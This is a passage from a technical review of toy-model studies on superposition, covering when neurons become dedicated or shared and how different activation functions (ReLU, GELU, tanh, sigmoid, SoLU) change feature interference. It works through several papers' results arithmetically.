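where M is the product of the decoding and encoding matrices. The ratio is 1 for an antipodal pair, which has a single overlap, and close to 0 when many small overlaps contribute. Its largest value over all features fell towards 0 as n grew. They also built artificial weights with a regular pattern resembling a Persian rug, which matched the loss of the trained networks, so the detailed arrangement of the overlaps made no difference.

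Guo and colleagues also place the polytopes in the regime with few active features and few dimensions. For 10,000 features, they approximate the interference as random noise, which predicts the trained networks' loss well. Making a feature more frequent has an effect at this scale similar to its effect on the pentagon. The feature occupies more dimensions and receives less noise, so its vector is shorter and its bias is less negative.

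ReLU remains a good readout in large models, but for a different reason. The calculation by Cowsik and colleagues implies that, for very sparse features, no other elementwise function can improve on ReLU's loss by more than a constant factor.

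## 2022 to 2024: dedicated and shared neurons when the activation sits in the hidden layer

The models that produced pentagons and antipodal pairs have a linear hidden layer, so their features have directions but no neurons to line up with. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, where it makes sense to ask which features have their own neurons. Features that were often active lined up with individual neurons, while rarer ones spread over shared neurons. Other researchers then found that neurons can serve several features even when there are enough neurons for all of them.

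### Ten features and five neurons

The first model of this kind adds one ReLU to the storage model:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Row k of W lists how strongly each feature drives neuron k, so an analyst can read W directly instead of working from WᵀW.

ReLU outputs are never negative, so the activations for two features are perpendicular (have an inner product of zero) only if no neuron responds to both. If five features have mutually perpendicular activations in a layer of five neurons, each must therefore have its own neuron. In a linear hidden layer, the five directions could be rotated together in any way and remain perpendicular.

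Elhage and colleagues used n = 10, m = 5 and Iᵢ = 0.75ⁱ. Such small networks are hard to train well, so the team trained 1,000 at each value of p and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| p | Dedicated neurons | Shared neurons | Features stored | Code in the shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | 5 | None |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Three features in two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Five features, with no simple pattern |
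| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 | One neuron separates important from unimportant features; important ones use two of the other three neurons, unimportant ones use one |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 | The same idea, with sets of three neurons or single neurons |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 | 10 | A different pair of neurons for each feature |

The code in the second row works like binary numbers. If the three features have weights of (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1) on the two neurons, then at full strength each feature alone produces activations of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), respectively. When only the first is active, the readouts are 1, −1 and 1, so the third feature receives a false signal of 1, which a bias of −1 on its readout removes. When only the third is active, the readouts are 0, 0 and 2, and the bias lowers the 2 to the correct value of 1.

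The scheme is less accurate for graded values. The third feature's readout at strength x is ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero up to half strength. The average squared error when the feature is active is 1/12, compared with 1/3 if the network always outputs zero for it.

Within each range of p in the table, the best networks all had the same arrangement of weights. Elhage and colleagues thought the change from dedicated to shared neurons looked like a neuron-level phase change, but they didn't see how to define it precisely.

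### How the network gets around its ReLU

This model is flawed because its task doesn't need the hidden ReLU. The network only has to reproduce its input, and the readout already has a ReLU to remove interference. Elhage and colleagues found that if the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, which moves the neurons into the range where a ReLU is linear.

Let c be a vector of hidden biases large enough that Wx + c is never negative. The hidden layer then outputs Wx + c, and the readout becomes

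x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + Wᵀc + b).

If the hidden bias c keeps every ReLU's input nonnegative, the hidden layer is linear. The output bias b can then absorb the constant Wᵀc, which leaves the earlier storage model, where features have no reason to line up with neurons. For a neuron with weights 1 and −1 on features between 0 and 1, a bias of 1 is enough to keep the input nonnegative.

Removing the hidden bias helps only in small networks. With enough features, the network can approximate a bias by averaging many of them, since the average of many independent values hardly changes from one input to the next. Elhage and colleagues kept the network small partly for this reason. They considered the flaw significant and moved on to a task that requires a nonlinearity.

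### Computing absolute values

The new task is to output the absolute value of every feature. An active feature now takes a value between −1 and 1, and the input and output weights are separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Positive biases don't help the network compute |x|. When values are spread evenly around zero, |x| has no correlation with x, so a network whose neurons stay in their linear range could do little better than output the average. With three features and six neurons, the trained network found the exact solution, in which each feature has one neuron for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x).

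Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with n = 100 features, m = 40 hidden neurons and importance Iᵢ = 0.8ⁱ. With two neurons per feature, 40 neurons can serve only 20 features exactly. Importance falls so quickly that the first 20 features account for about 99% of the total.

All neurons were dedicated at p = 1 and p = 0.3. At p = 0.1 a few neurons responded weakly to a second feature. At p = 0.03 a small number of neurons each served many unimportant features, and that group grew as p fell further. By p = 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic.

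At intermediate sparsity, the same layer contained both dedicated and shared neurons, and the most important features tended to get dedicated ones. Many neurons also had one large weight for a main feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations came nearly all from the main feature, while their weak activations came from several features. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their SoLU language models and found the resemblance encouraging but only suggestive.

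These experiments show how the weights change with p but not how much performance the network gains by sharing neurons. As Elhage and colleagues point out, changing p changes the task, so losses at different values of p aren't comparable.

### Unequal weights and an inhibiting neuron

Elhage and colleagues examined one absolute-value network with only a little superposition to see how shared neurons compute. Most of its weights implemented the two-neuron solution, and the rest formed two instances of an arrangement they call asymmetric superposition.

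Suppose one neuron handles the positive side of feature a and the negative side of feature b. The simplest choice is input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and 1. When a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron outputs 1 and both readouts receive 1, so b's readout is 1 when it should be 0. When a = 0 and b = −1, the neuron again outputs 1, and a's readout is 1 when it should be 0.

The network instead used input weights such as 2 and −1/2, with output weights of 1/2 and 2.

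| Active feature | Neuron's output | Signal to a's readout | Signal to b's readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| b = −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

Both correct signals are intact. The false signal to a has fallen from 1 to 1/4, but the false signal to b has risen from 1 to 4.

A second neuron removes the large error by strongly inhibiting b's output whenever a would otherwise raise it. If that neuron outputs a when a is positive and feeds into b's readout with a weight of −5, the readout's total input is 4a − 5a = −a, which the output ReLU turns into zero. The squared error on inputs with one active feature is then at most 1/16, compared with 1 for the simpler weights.

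The inhibition causes errors when both features are active. With a = 1 and b = −1, the shared neuron outputs 2.5, and b's readout receives 5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1. For rare features, this happens with probability proportional to p². In this arrangement, the hidden ReLU separates positive from negative values, and the output ReLU discards the excess inhibition. A few small weights remained unexplained.

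### Equal losses and different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that whether a layer with more neurons than features has only dedicated neurons depends on how training goes, so scarcity is not the only cause of shared neurons.

Their network receives its features already in superposition. A fixed random matrix P compresses n = 512 features into 64 dimensions, and the network must recover the original features from the compressed vector:

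h = ReLU(L₁Px + b)

y = L₂h

The output has no activation function, so only the hidden ReLU can remove interference. Each feature was active with probability 1/64, so an input had eight active features on average. The number of hidden neurons, m, is independent of the 64 input dimensions and was 1,024 in most runs, twice the number of features.

Jermyn and colleagues classified neurons by activating one feature at a time at full strength. They divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features and counted the neuron as dedicated if the ratio exceeded 0.999.

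Networks that differed only in learning rate, the size of the training steps, reached the same loss with very different numbers of dedicated neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one dedicated neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that nearly met the threshold. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most features. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't work out what those neurons were computing.

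Dedicated neurons had moderately negative biases, which set weak false signals to zero, while shared neurons had positive ones. Jermyn and colleagues therefore shifted all the biases by −1 at the start of training. No neuron fires at first after this shift, and a neuron that never fires receives no gradient, so they also applied weight decay to the biases, which moved them slowly back towards zero until the neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the result would be a minimum of the original loss.

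With this method, the networks had many dedicated neurons at every learning rate. The exact starting bias made little difference if it was below about −√p, which is −0.125 here. √p is the typical size of a neuron's input at the start.

The effect on the loss depended on the width of the layer.

| Hidden neurons | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
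| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Jermyn and colleagues concluded that dedicated neurons don't increase the loss, even when there are fewer neurons than features. Their comparison supports this only up to 128 neurons. Between 256 and 512 neurons, the networks with ordinary biases, which had fewer dedicated neurons, did slightly better. They tentatively suggest that networks share neurons among features to cope with having too few for their task.

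Wider layers need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by leaving out some of the connections at random, but leaving out even a modest share raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that if a network spent computation only on active neurons, splitting a shared neuron into dedicated ones would add almost no computation. They pointed to mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons on each input, as a partial step towards this.

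### What the remaining shared neurons do

Even the networks with the most dedicated neurons kept some shared ones, about as many as there were input dimensions. There were 33 shared neurons with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64 and 130 with 128.

Together, these neurons implement a linear map that passes the 64-dimensional input through almost unchanged. Their positive biases keep them in the linear range of the ReLU, as in the flawed storage model of Elhage and colleagues. This map needs only 64 neurons, but the count was always slightly higher, and nobody could say why. The map raises each feature's output slightly, in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. This helps because the best estimate of a feature that might be present is never exactly zero.

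The dedicated neurons are mainly responsible for separating real features from interference. A single ReLU neuron has one bend in its response. With p = 1/64, the neuron's output was zero until the feature reached a strength of about 0.4, since a weaker signal probably came from other features, and then rose linearly. Features with two dedicated neurons had a second bend at about 0.8, above which the output closely followed the true value. With rarer features (p = 1/256), false signals are less common, and the bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6.

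Dedicated neurons became scarcer when many features were active together. The decline was gradual, beginning at about 16 active features per input, and almost no dedicated neurons remained at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions.

### Other activation functions and tasks

Jermyn and colleagues also tried GELU. Negative starting biases again produced dedicated neurons, but only in a narrow range around −1, close to the lowest point of the GELU curve, and only when the starting weights were small enough for the bias to dominate. The dip in GELU sits at a fixed place, whereas multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number just multiplies its output by the same number. With SoLU, the networks behaved so differently that the team stopped and reported no clear result.

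The absolute-value task also behaved differently from feature recovery. With 2,048 neurons, networks with more dedicated neurons had a lower loss, so sharing was worse, not just equivalent. Training still often produced shared neurons. A starting bias of −1 led to dedicated neurons only if the biases also decayed slowly or the learning rate was high. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that this task takes longer to learn, so faster decay moved the biases out of the useful range too early.

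They also compared negative starting biases with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute activations to the loss. The biases gave a similar number of dedicated neurons and a slightly lower loss. The penalty changes which solution is best, whereas the biases affect which of several solutions training reaches. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, an L1 penalty on the hidden layer removed superposition easily but raised the loss.

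The number of dedicated neurons in a trained network depends on the learning rate and the starting biases as well as the activation function. Comparing two activation functions under a single training recipe can't fully separate these causes, especially since the same starting bias doesn't suit ReLU and GELU equally well.

### Sharing by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) describe another way for neurons to become shared when there are plenty of them, called incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens the overlap.

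*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report from the same team, works through the mechanism in a small network with m ≥ n. The hidden layer is linear, the readout is ReLU(WᵀWx) with no biases, and each training input contains exactly one feature at strength 1. An L1 penalty on the hidden activations gives the neuron axes a special role that the linear layer would otherwise lack. The loss is

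L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in wᵢ and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

At first every feature has small weights on all the neurons. Ignoring constant factors, the first term makes each weight grow at a rate of (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) times its own size, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate λ. A weight therefore grows only if its size exceeds

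θ = λ / (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²).

With λ = 0.01 and ‖wᵢ‖² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As ‖wᵢ‖² approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights until one remains, usually the one that started out largest. This takes training time on the order of 1/λ.

Two features collide if their largest starting weights fall on the same neuron, which happens with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is about n²/(2m).

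What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights. If they are the same, the features interfere, both weights shrink, and at least one feature loses the neuron. If they are opposite, the overlap is negative and the readout ReLU removes it. The loss then gives no reason to separate the two features, and they stay on the neuron as an antipodal pair. Half of all collisions are of this kind, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

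n²/(4m).

For n = 256, this predicts 64 shared neurons when m = 256 and four when m = 4,096. The team trained networks across this range and found that both the trend and the factor of 1/4 held. By the same formula, bringing the expected number below one takes more than 16,000 neurons, so adding neurons is an inefficient remedy. The team suggested copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and training further, in the hope that each copy would keep one feature.

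The result depends on features never occurring together in training, because only then is an antipodal pair free of error. A commenter on the preliminary report predicted that sharing would decline sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were often active together. One author agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely coincide. Jermyn and colleagues used eight active features per input, and with suitable biases they found a dedicated neuron for nearly every feature at m = 2n. The two networks differ in too many other ways for this to establish whether co-occurrence reduces sharing.

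A hidden ReLU would prevent two features from sharing a neuron as an antipodal pair. The second feature makes the neuron's activation negative, so the ReLU would set it to zero and lose the feature. The team noted that sharing can be harmless for other reasons, for instance if the context shows which of two features is present, and a hidden ReLU wouldn't prevent that kind of sharing.

Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. Noise probably acts much like the penalty. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training a network to withstand random noise adds three implicit terms to its loss that lead neurons to fire rarely and specialize.

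### Why non-negative activity favours dedicated neurons

Neuroscientists have similarly asked why many neurons respond to a single variable, such as the animal's position, while others respond to mixtures. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that two constraints are enough to favour dedicated neurons in a linear network. Activity can't be negative, like firing rates, and the network must use as little energy as possible, measured as average squared activity.

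A neuron's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean. If the variables have a mean of zero, the neuron's mean is its bias, which must be large enough to keep its activity nonnegative. If two independent variables are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, a dedicated neuron with weight 1 needs a bias of 1. A neuron with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has the same variance, but its input can fall to −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4.

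| Weights of the two neurons | Total variance | Total squared bias | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.67 | 2 | 2.67 |
| (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.67 | 3.92 | 4.59 |

If activity could be negative, neither pair would need a bias, and both would use the same energy. The theorem holds the total variance fixed so that the network can't save energy by switching off. Whittington and colleagues extended it to networks that receive only a mixture of the variables and must predict the data from their activity. They later corrected this second theorem by adding missing assumptions, without which it fails.

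In experiments on shallow linear networks with six variables, neurons specialized only when all the constraints were present, including a penalty on the weights. Constraints that only made activity sparse did not have this effect, which the researchers took as evidence that ReLU works through non-negativity rather than sparsity.

This seems to conflict with the collision model, in which an L1 penalty aligned features with neurons without any non-negativity. Differences in the data probably explain this. When only one feature is active at a time, spreading it equally over two neurons raises the sum of absolute activations by a factor of 1.41, so the penalty favours dedicated neurons. When two variables are always active and uniformly distributed around zero, spreading each equally over both neurons lowers the sum by about 6% on average, so the penalty slightly favours mixing.

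Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced the assumption of independence with an exact condition. They studied linear autoencoders that have more neurons than variables, reconstruct their input perfectly, keep their activity non-negative, and minimize the energy of their activity and weights. The condition depends on whether the variables can take extreme values together.

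Suppose again that two uncorrelated variables run from −1 to 1. Two dedicated neurons each need a bias of 1, so their squared biases total 2. A shared neuron that adds the variables needs a bias equal to the size of their lowest sum. If both variables can be −1 at once, that bias is 2 and its square is 4, so the shared neuron uses more energy. If the sum never goes below −1.2, the square is 1.44, and the shared neuron uses less. The two options use equal energy when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

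The data can be plotted as points in a square. If the variables are uncorrelated, the best representation has dedicated neurons when the smallest convex shape around the points contains the circle that touches all four sides of the square. For correlated variables, the circle becomes an ellipse. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best representation from dedicated to mixed neurons. A standard measure of statistical dependence did not predict which datasets would produce mixing.

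Independent sparse features meet the condition, because any combination of their values can occur. With enough neurons and an energy penalty, the theory therefore predicts dedicated neurons, however rare the features are. It does not cover networks with too few neurons, where Elhage and colleagues found sharing. Jermyn and colleagues trained their decoder networks without an energy penalty in most runs, which may partly explain why solutions with dedicated neurons and solutions with shared neurons had equal losses.

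Dorrell and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. In one task, a ReLU network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, the hidden layer used separate neurons for the two answers when every combination occurred. Removing the corner combinations from the training data made neurons mix the two answers, while removing those along the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the full range of combinations in place had a weaker effect than removing the corners. Without the penalties and the non-negativity constraint, the two answers did not separate even when they were independent.

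A ReLU meets the non-negativity requirement automatically. GELU and SiLU meet it only approximately, because they allow small negative outputs. The theory's reason for alignment doesn't apply to a tanh layer, where activations can be as negative as they are positive. Later toy experiments compared tanh and ReLU hidden layers directly.

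## 2023 to 2025: swapping the activation function in the same toy model

Researchers can isolate the effect of an activation function by changing it and keeping the rest of a toy model fixed. Some have changed the function in the readout of the storage model, where it determines how much interference reaches the output. Others have changed it in the hidden layer, where it affects what individual neurons respond to.

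### What the inactive partner reads

Suppose two features share one dimension as an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], and the readout has no bias. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the two readout values before the activation function are 1 and −1. The activation function f turns these into f(1) and f(−1), which should equal 1 and 0.

| Readout function | Active feature reads | Inactive partner reads | Total squared error |
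|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReLU | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.84 | −0.16 | 0.05 |
| SiLU | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.14 |
| tanh | 0.76 | −0.76 | 0.64 |

This predicts that antipodal pairs work best with ReLU, somewhat less well with GELU and SiLU, and badly with tanh.

Graded values show the consequences for rare features. Let active values be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the two features have importance 1 and I. Write A for the average of (x − f(x))², the error on the active feature, and B for the average of f(−x)², the error on its partner. If the features are so rare that they almost never occur together, the losses are

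storing both as a pair: (1 + I)(A + B)p

storing only the first: (A + I/3)p.

For ReLU, A and B are both zero, so the pair is better for any I above zero once p is small enough. For GELU, A and B are both 0.019, and the pair is better only if I is above about 0.06. For SiLU, they are both 0.035, and I must be above about 0.13. With GELU and SiLU, a feature below the threshold isn't worth storing however rare the two features become, because the harm from interference is proportional to p, just like the benefit of storing the feature. For tanh, B is 0.24, and the pair is never better.

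### How bias and length change the prediction

A trained network can also adjust its biases and the lengths of its feature directions. The rescaling that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use to restore weakened signals is exact only for ReLU. With GELU and SiLU, lengthening the directions also changes the shape of the response.

This hardly matters for features that are always either 0 or 1. A GELU readout with ‖wᵢ‖² = 4.14 and a bias of −3 returns 1.00 for the active feature, about 0 for its partner, and −0.004 for both when neither is active. But the same readout returns −0.16 instead of 0.5 for a feature at half strength, so these settings don't suit features that take intermediate values.

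Tanh gains little from either adjustment. The readout must return 0 both when nothing is active and when only the partner is, but tanh is steepest at 0 and flat near −1 and 1. The sigmoid is the same curve, shifted and rescaled so that one flat part lies at 0, and a strongly negative bias moves inactive features onto that part. The two functions therefore differ here because an absent feature has the value 0. If it had the value −1, tanh could suppress interference as the sigmoid does.

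Some kinds of superposition can work even when f(−1) has a bad value. Cubing −1 gives −1, as in the linear case, but overlap still helps with a cubic readout when features are rare, because the gain comes from many small overlaps instead of a few large ones. The proof by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner fits m³ unit directions into m dimensions with overlaps of order 1/√m at most. They doubt that training finds such an elaborate arrangement.

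They also proved that if active values follow a normal distribution, no elementwise readout can reduce the loss by more than a constant times m. Without overlap the reduction is of order pm, so a better activation function can increase this reduction by a factor of order 1/p at most.

### Six functions in three models

In *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, Lad and Kostolansky (2023) trained the storage model with six readout functions. They used three model sizes: ten features of decreasing importance in five dimensions, two features in one dimension, and 200 equally important features in 20 dimensions.

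| Function | Ten features in five dimensions | Two features in one dimension | 200 features in 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Mostly separate features when dense, antipodal pairs when rare | Both features share when p is below 0.1, whatever their importance | Plateaus at 1 and 1/2 dimension per feature |
| GELU and SiLU | Many antipodal pairs; usually at most two features per neuron, with one dominant | One feature often keeps the dimension even when p is low | No plateaus; the two curves are very similar |
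| Sigmoid | Weak overlaps among many features as soon as p is below 1 | Much like ReLU | Nearly 20 features per dimension when features are rare |
| tanh | Only the most important features, at every p | Nearly linear, with a small difference where importances are similar | About one feature per dimension |
| SoLU | Overlap at every p | Heavy sharing, with some preference for the more important feature when dense | Nearly 20 features per dimension when features are rare |

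The tanh result matches the calculation. The difference between ReLU and its smooth relatives is also in the expected direction, since GELU and SiLU should leave some unequal features unshared even at very low p. The figures for GELU and SiLU apply only to weights of 1 and −1 without a bias, so they don't give the exact boundaries of the trained phase diagrams.

Because the hidden layer is linear, the counts of features per neuron are less informative than the overlaps in WᵀW.

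Lad and Kostolansky describe sharing at low p as an inability to encode rare features. For ReLU, however, sharing is the better solution at low p, according to the earlier loss calculations. The article doesn't report losses or how many networks they trained at each setting, so readers can't check whether the differences between functions exceed the variation between runs.

Only ReLU showed plateaus. Lad and Kostolansky suggest this may be because it is the only one of the six functions that isn't smooth. A more specific explanation is that ReLU can store at most 2m features without interference. With GELU or SiLU, even antipodal pairs interfere, so going past 2m features causes a less abrupt change.

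### Why SoLU depends on the size of the model

In language models, SoLU acted on the neurons, but in the storage model it acts on the reconstructed features. It therefore makes the outputs suppress one another and does not push features to align with neurons.

Outputs compete more strongly when there are more of them. In an antipodal pair with only two outputs, when one feature has strength 1, its output is 0.88 and its partner's is −0.12, slightly better than with GELU. With 198 more outputs at zero, the same feature's output is about 0.01, because the softmax divides its weight among 200 outputs. For the output to be 1, the input to the activation function must be about 4.15 instead of 1. With that scaling, a feature at half strength gives an output of 0.08 instead of 0.5.

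Lad and Kostolansky likewise argue that SoLU suits this task badly, because the target is a vector of independent values, none of which should dominate. This experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that SoLU made strongly firing neurons in language models easier to interpret.

### Counting features by the length of their directions

Lad and Kostolansky report nearly 20 features per dimension for sigmoid and SoLU in the largest model. These figures can't be right as counts, because the model has 200 features in 20 dimensions and so can store at most ten per dimension.

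The measure probably explains the discrepancy, because m/Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖² gives the number of dimensions per feature only when stored directions have length of about 1. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that the measure adds up weight magnitudes and wasn't intended as a general measure of superposition. If all 200 features had a squared length of 2, the sum would be 400, and the measure would give 20 features per dimension.

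The sigmoid strongly favors long feature directions. Without a bias, it returns 0.5 for an absent feature. At p = 0.01 the average value of a feature is 0.005, and the model needs a bias of about −5.3 to return this by default. An active feature must then raise its readout by about 7.5 to return 0.9. With a squared length of 7.5, only 53 stored features would produce the same figure of 20 per dimension. The reported figure is therefore consistent with either 53 features with long directions or 200 with shorter ones.

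The measure may also obscure plateaus for the other functions. If we ignore biases, a GELU pair has its lowest loss on rare features when the squared length is about 1.2, so the measure would give about 0.4 dimensions per feature instead of 0.5. If the lengths changed with p, this value would change even if the number of pairs stayed the same.

Capacity avoids this problem because multiplying every feature direction by the same number leaves it unchanged. However, it does not take the activation function into account. Shi and colleagues propose a measure that does, called the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features that one readout from a given class can recover to within a stated tolerance, divided by m. For two rare features in one dimension, it is 2 if the readout can use a ReLU, and 0 if the readout must be linear and recover more than half of each feature's variance.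 Because it counts features, it cannot exceed ten in the 200-feature model.

### Twenty-six more functions

An independent researcher later tried 26 alternatives to ReLU in two informal projects. In one, the researcher reran the original storage-model code with the activation function replaced, at sparsities up to p = 0.001. In the other, they used code for studying how superposition develops during training. The researcher started without predictions, and the write-ups don't describe repeated runs with different random starting weights.

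Both projects found limited superposition with tanh. Both described GELU as a softer version of ReLU that usually produced somewhat less superposition, but they also listed it among the functions with the most. They disagreed with each other, and with Lad and Kostolansky, about the sigmoid and SoLU.

| Function | Lad and Kostolansky | Storage-model rerun | Training-focused rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
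| Sigmoid | Overlap among many features as soon as p is below 1 | Very strong overlap among unimportant features, possibly due to a bug | Limited superposition outside antipodal pairs |
| SoLU | Overlap at every p | More than ReLU when dense, less when rare, but with many weak overlaps | Among the functions with the most superposition |

The researcher suggested that differences between the models or the lack of a LayerNorm might explain the conflicts, but a missing LayerNorm can't explain why two toy models that both lack one disagree. For SoLU, model size is a better candidate, since its outputs compete more strongly when there are more of them. For the sigmoid, large weights might look like heavy superposition in one kind of plot but not another, though none of these experiments tests that.

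Both projects found that networks with different activation functions could differ greatly in superposition while reaching similar losses. The researcher took this as a sign that networks could give up some superposition with little increase in loss, but the loss figures are weak support for that. Losses in the storage-model rerun were between 0.0001 and 0.001, while at p = 0.001 a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only about 0.0003 for a feature of importance 1. Dividing each loss by the loss of this all-zero network at the same p would give a useful comparison.

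These experiments also all used independent features. With correlated features, changing the width alone can change the form of superposition. Prieto and colleagues found that a ReLU network with fewer than six dimensions arranged its features in a circle, much as a linear network would, while one with six or more used antipodal pairs.

### Tanh and ReLU in the hidden layer

The theory of non-negative activity gives a reason for hidden neurons to specialize with ReLU but not with tanh. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compared the two activation functions directly.

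Their basic network had one hidden layer and sorted four clusters of inputs into two classes, two clusters per class. The task requires the hidden layer to represent only the class. They then tested whether a linear classifier could read other groupings of the clusters from the hidden layer, which the network had never learned to output. During training, these groupings became easier to read in ReLU networks and harder to read in tanh networks. The ReLU layer kept more information about the inputs, while the tanh layer increasingly represented only the class.

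The learning rule explains the difference. Alleman and colleagues fixed the output weights and trained only the input weights w of each hidden neuron. On each step these change by

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the center of cluster i, εᵢ is the output error on that cluster times the neuron's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. Suppose two clusters belong to the same class and have the same ε, and the neuron currently receives 2 from the first and −0.5 from the second.

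| Function | Slope at 2 | Slope at −0.5 | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | Learns only from the first cluster |
| tanh | 0.07 | 0.79 | Learns about 11 times as much from the second cluster |

The ReLU neuron therefore responds even more strongly to the cluster it already favors, so random differences in the starting weights produce neurons that specialize in different clusters. The tanh neuron moves towards the cluster it responds to less and ends up responding to the whole class.

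Alleman and colleagues then tested which property of tanh was responsible. Flatness at both ends mattered most. When they clipped the ReLU at 1, which made it flat at both ends, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect.

A clipped ReLU is never negative, so non-negativity can't explain the difference between ReLU and tanh on this task. This shows that non-negative activity alone isn't enough to make neurons specialize, but it doesn't refute the earlier theory, which covers a different kind of network.

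The difference varied in size but persisted in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and in image classifiers, including ResNet-18. Noise in the training inputs weakened it, and with enough noise, tanh networks switched sharply to representations that kept the input structure, as ReLU networks do.

These experiments measure which distinctions between inputs a layer keeps, not whether it stores more features than it has neurons. They relate to superposition mainly through the question of which neurons specialize.

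### How neurons divide up the classes

van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, asked which neurons respond to which classes in very wide networks. They calculated the typical solution among all the weights that fit the training data and checked it by sampling trained networks. In one test, a network with 500 hidden neurons sorted 500 unrelated inputs into three classes.

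| Hidden function | What the neurons did |
|---|---|
| Linear | Every neuron responded to all classes, with different strengths |
| Sigmoid | Large groups of neurons shared the same response pattern, often to two of the three classes |
| ReLU | Three very active neurons each responded to one class; the others carried little information about the classes |

All three networks had similar kernels. A kernel records how similarly the hidden layer responds to the two inputs in each pair, so rotating the neurons doesn't change it. Measuring only the kernel would have missed the three dedicated neurons in the ReLU network, and WᵀW has the same limitation.

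This partly conflicts with Alleman and colleagues, who found that tanh and ReLU networks differed even in their kernels. The two studies used different training procedures and data. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled networks after long training with added noise, and their regularization on the output weights depended on the size of the dataset. They found the same kinds of coding when they trained without noise, but they consider the dataset-dependent regularization crucial and know of no common training recipe that uses it. Standard networks may therefore not show such clear patterns.

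The sigmoid's patterns also depended on the target values. When the target for the wrong classes was 0.1, some groups of neurons responded to single classes and others to pairs of classes. At 0.5, no group responded to single classes, and a small group responded to all three. The activation function alone therefore doesn't determine whether neurons are dedicated to single classes.

### Changing the axes without changing the curve

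A tanh layer can still favor the neuron axes, even though tanh doesn't make neurons specialize as ReLU does. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that applies tanh to the length of the whole vector and keeps its direction:

f(z) = tanh(‖z‖) · z/‖z‖.

The two functions give the same output along every neuron axis, so both map (1, 0) to (0.76, 0). They differ between the axes because only ordinary tanh treats some directions differently from others. It maps (1, 1) to (0.76, 0.76), while the other version maps it to (0.63, 0.63).

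Bird trained autoencoders with either ordinary tanh or a rotation-symmetric version of it, and with no other component that favored particular axes. With ordinary tanh, the activations tended to gather in dense clusters around the neuron axes. With the rotation-symmetric version, they usually stayed spread out smoothly. A similar comparison using variants of Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs where ReLU is flat, gave the same result. Preliminary results also linked the clustering to higher reconstruction error.

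This supports the idea that applying a function to each neuron separately creates a privileged basis, which training then uses. It doesn't establish that each cluster corresponds to one feature, so ordinary tanh can produce axis-aligned clusters without dedicated neurons.

### Tasks that need products

The best activation function also depends on what the hidden layer must compute. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) trains two-layer networks on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Its main experiments use GELU, and others use different functions.

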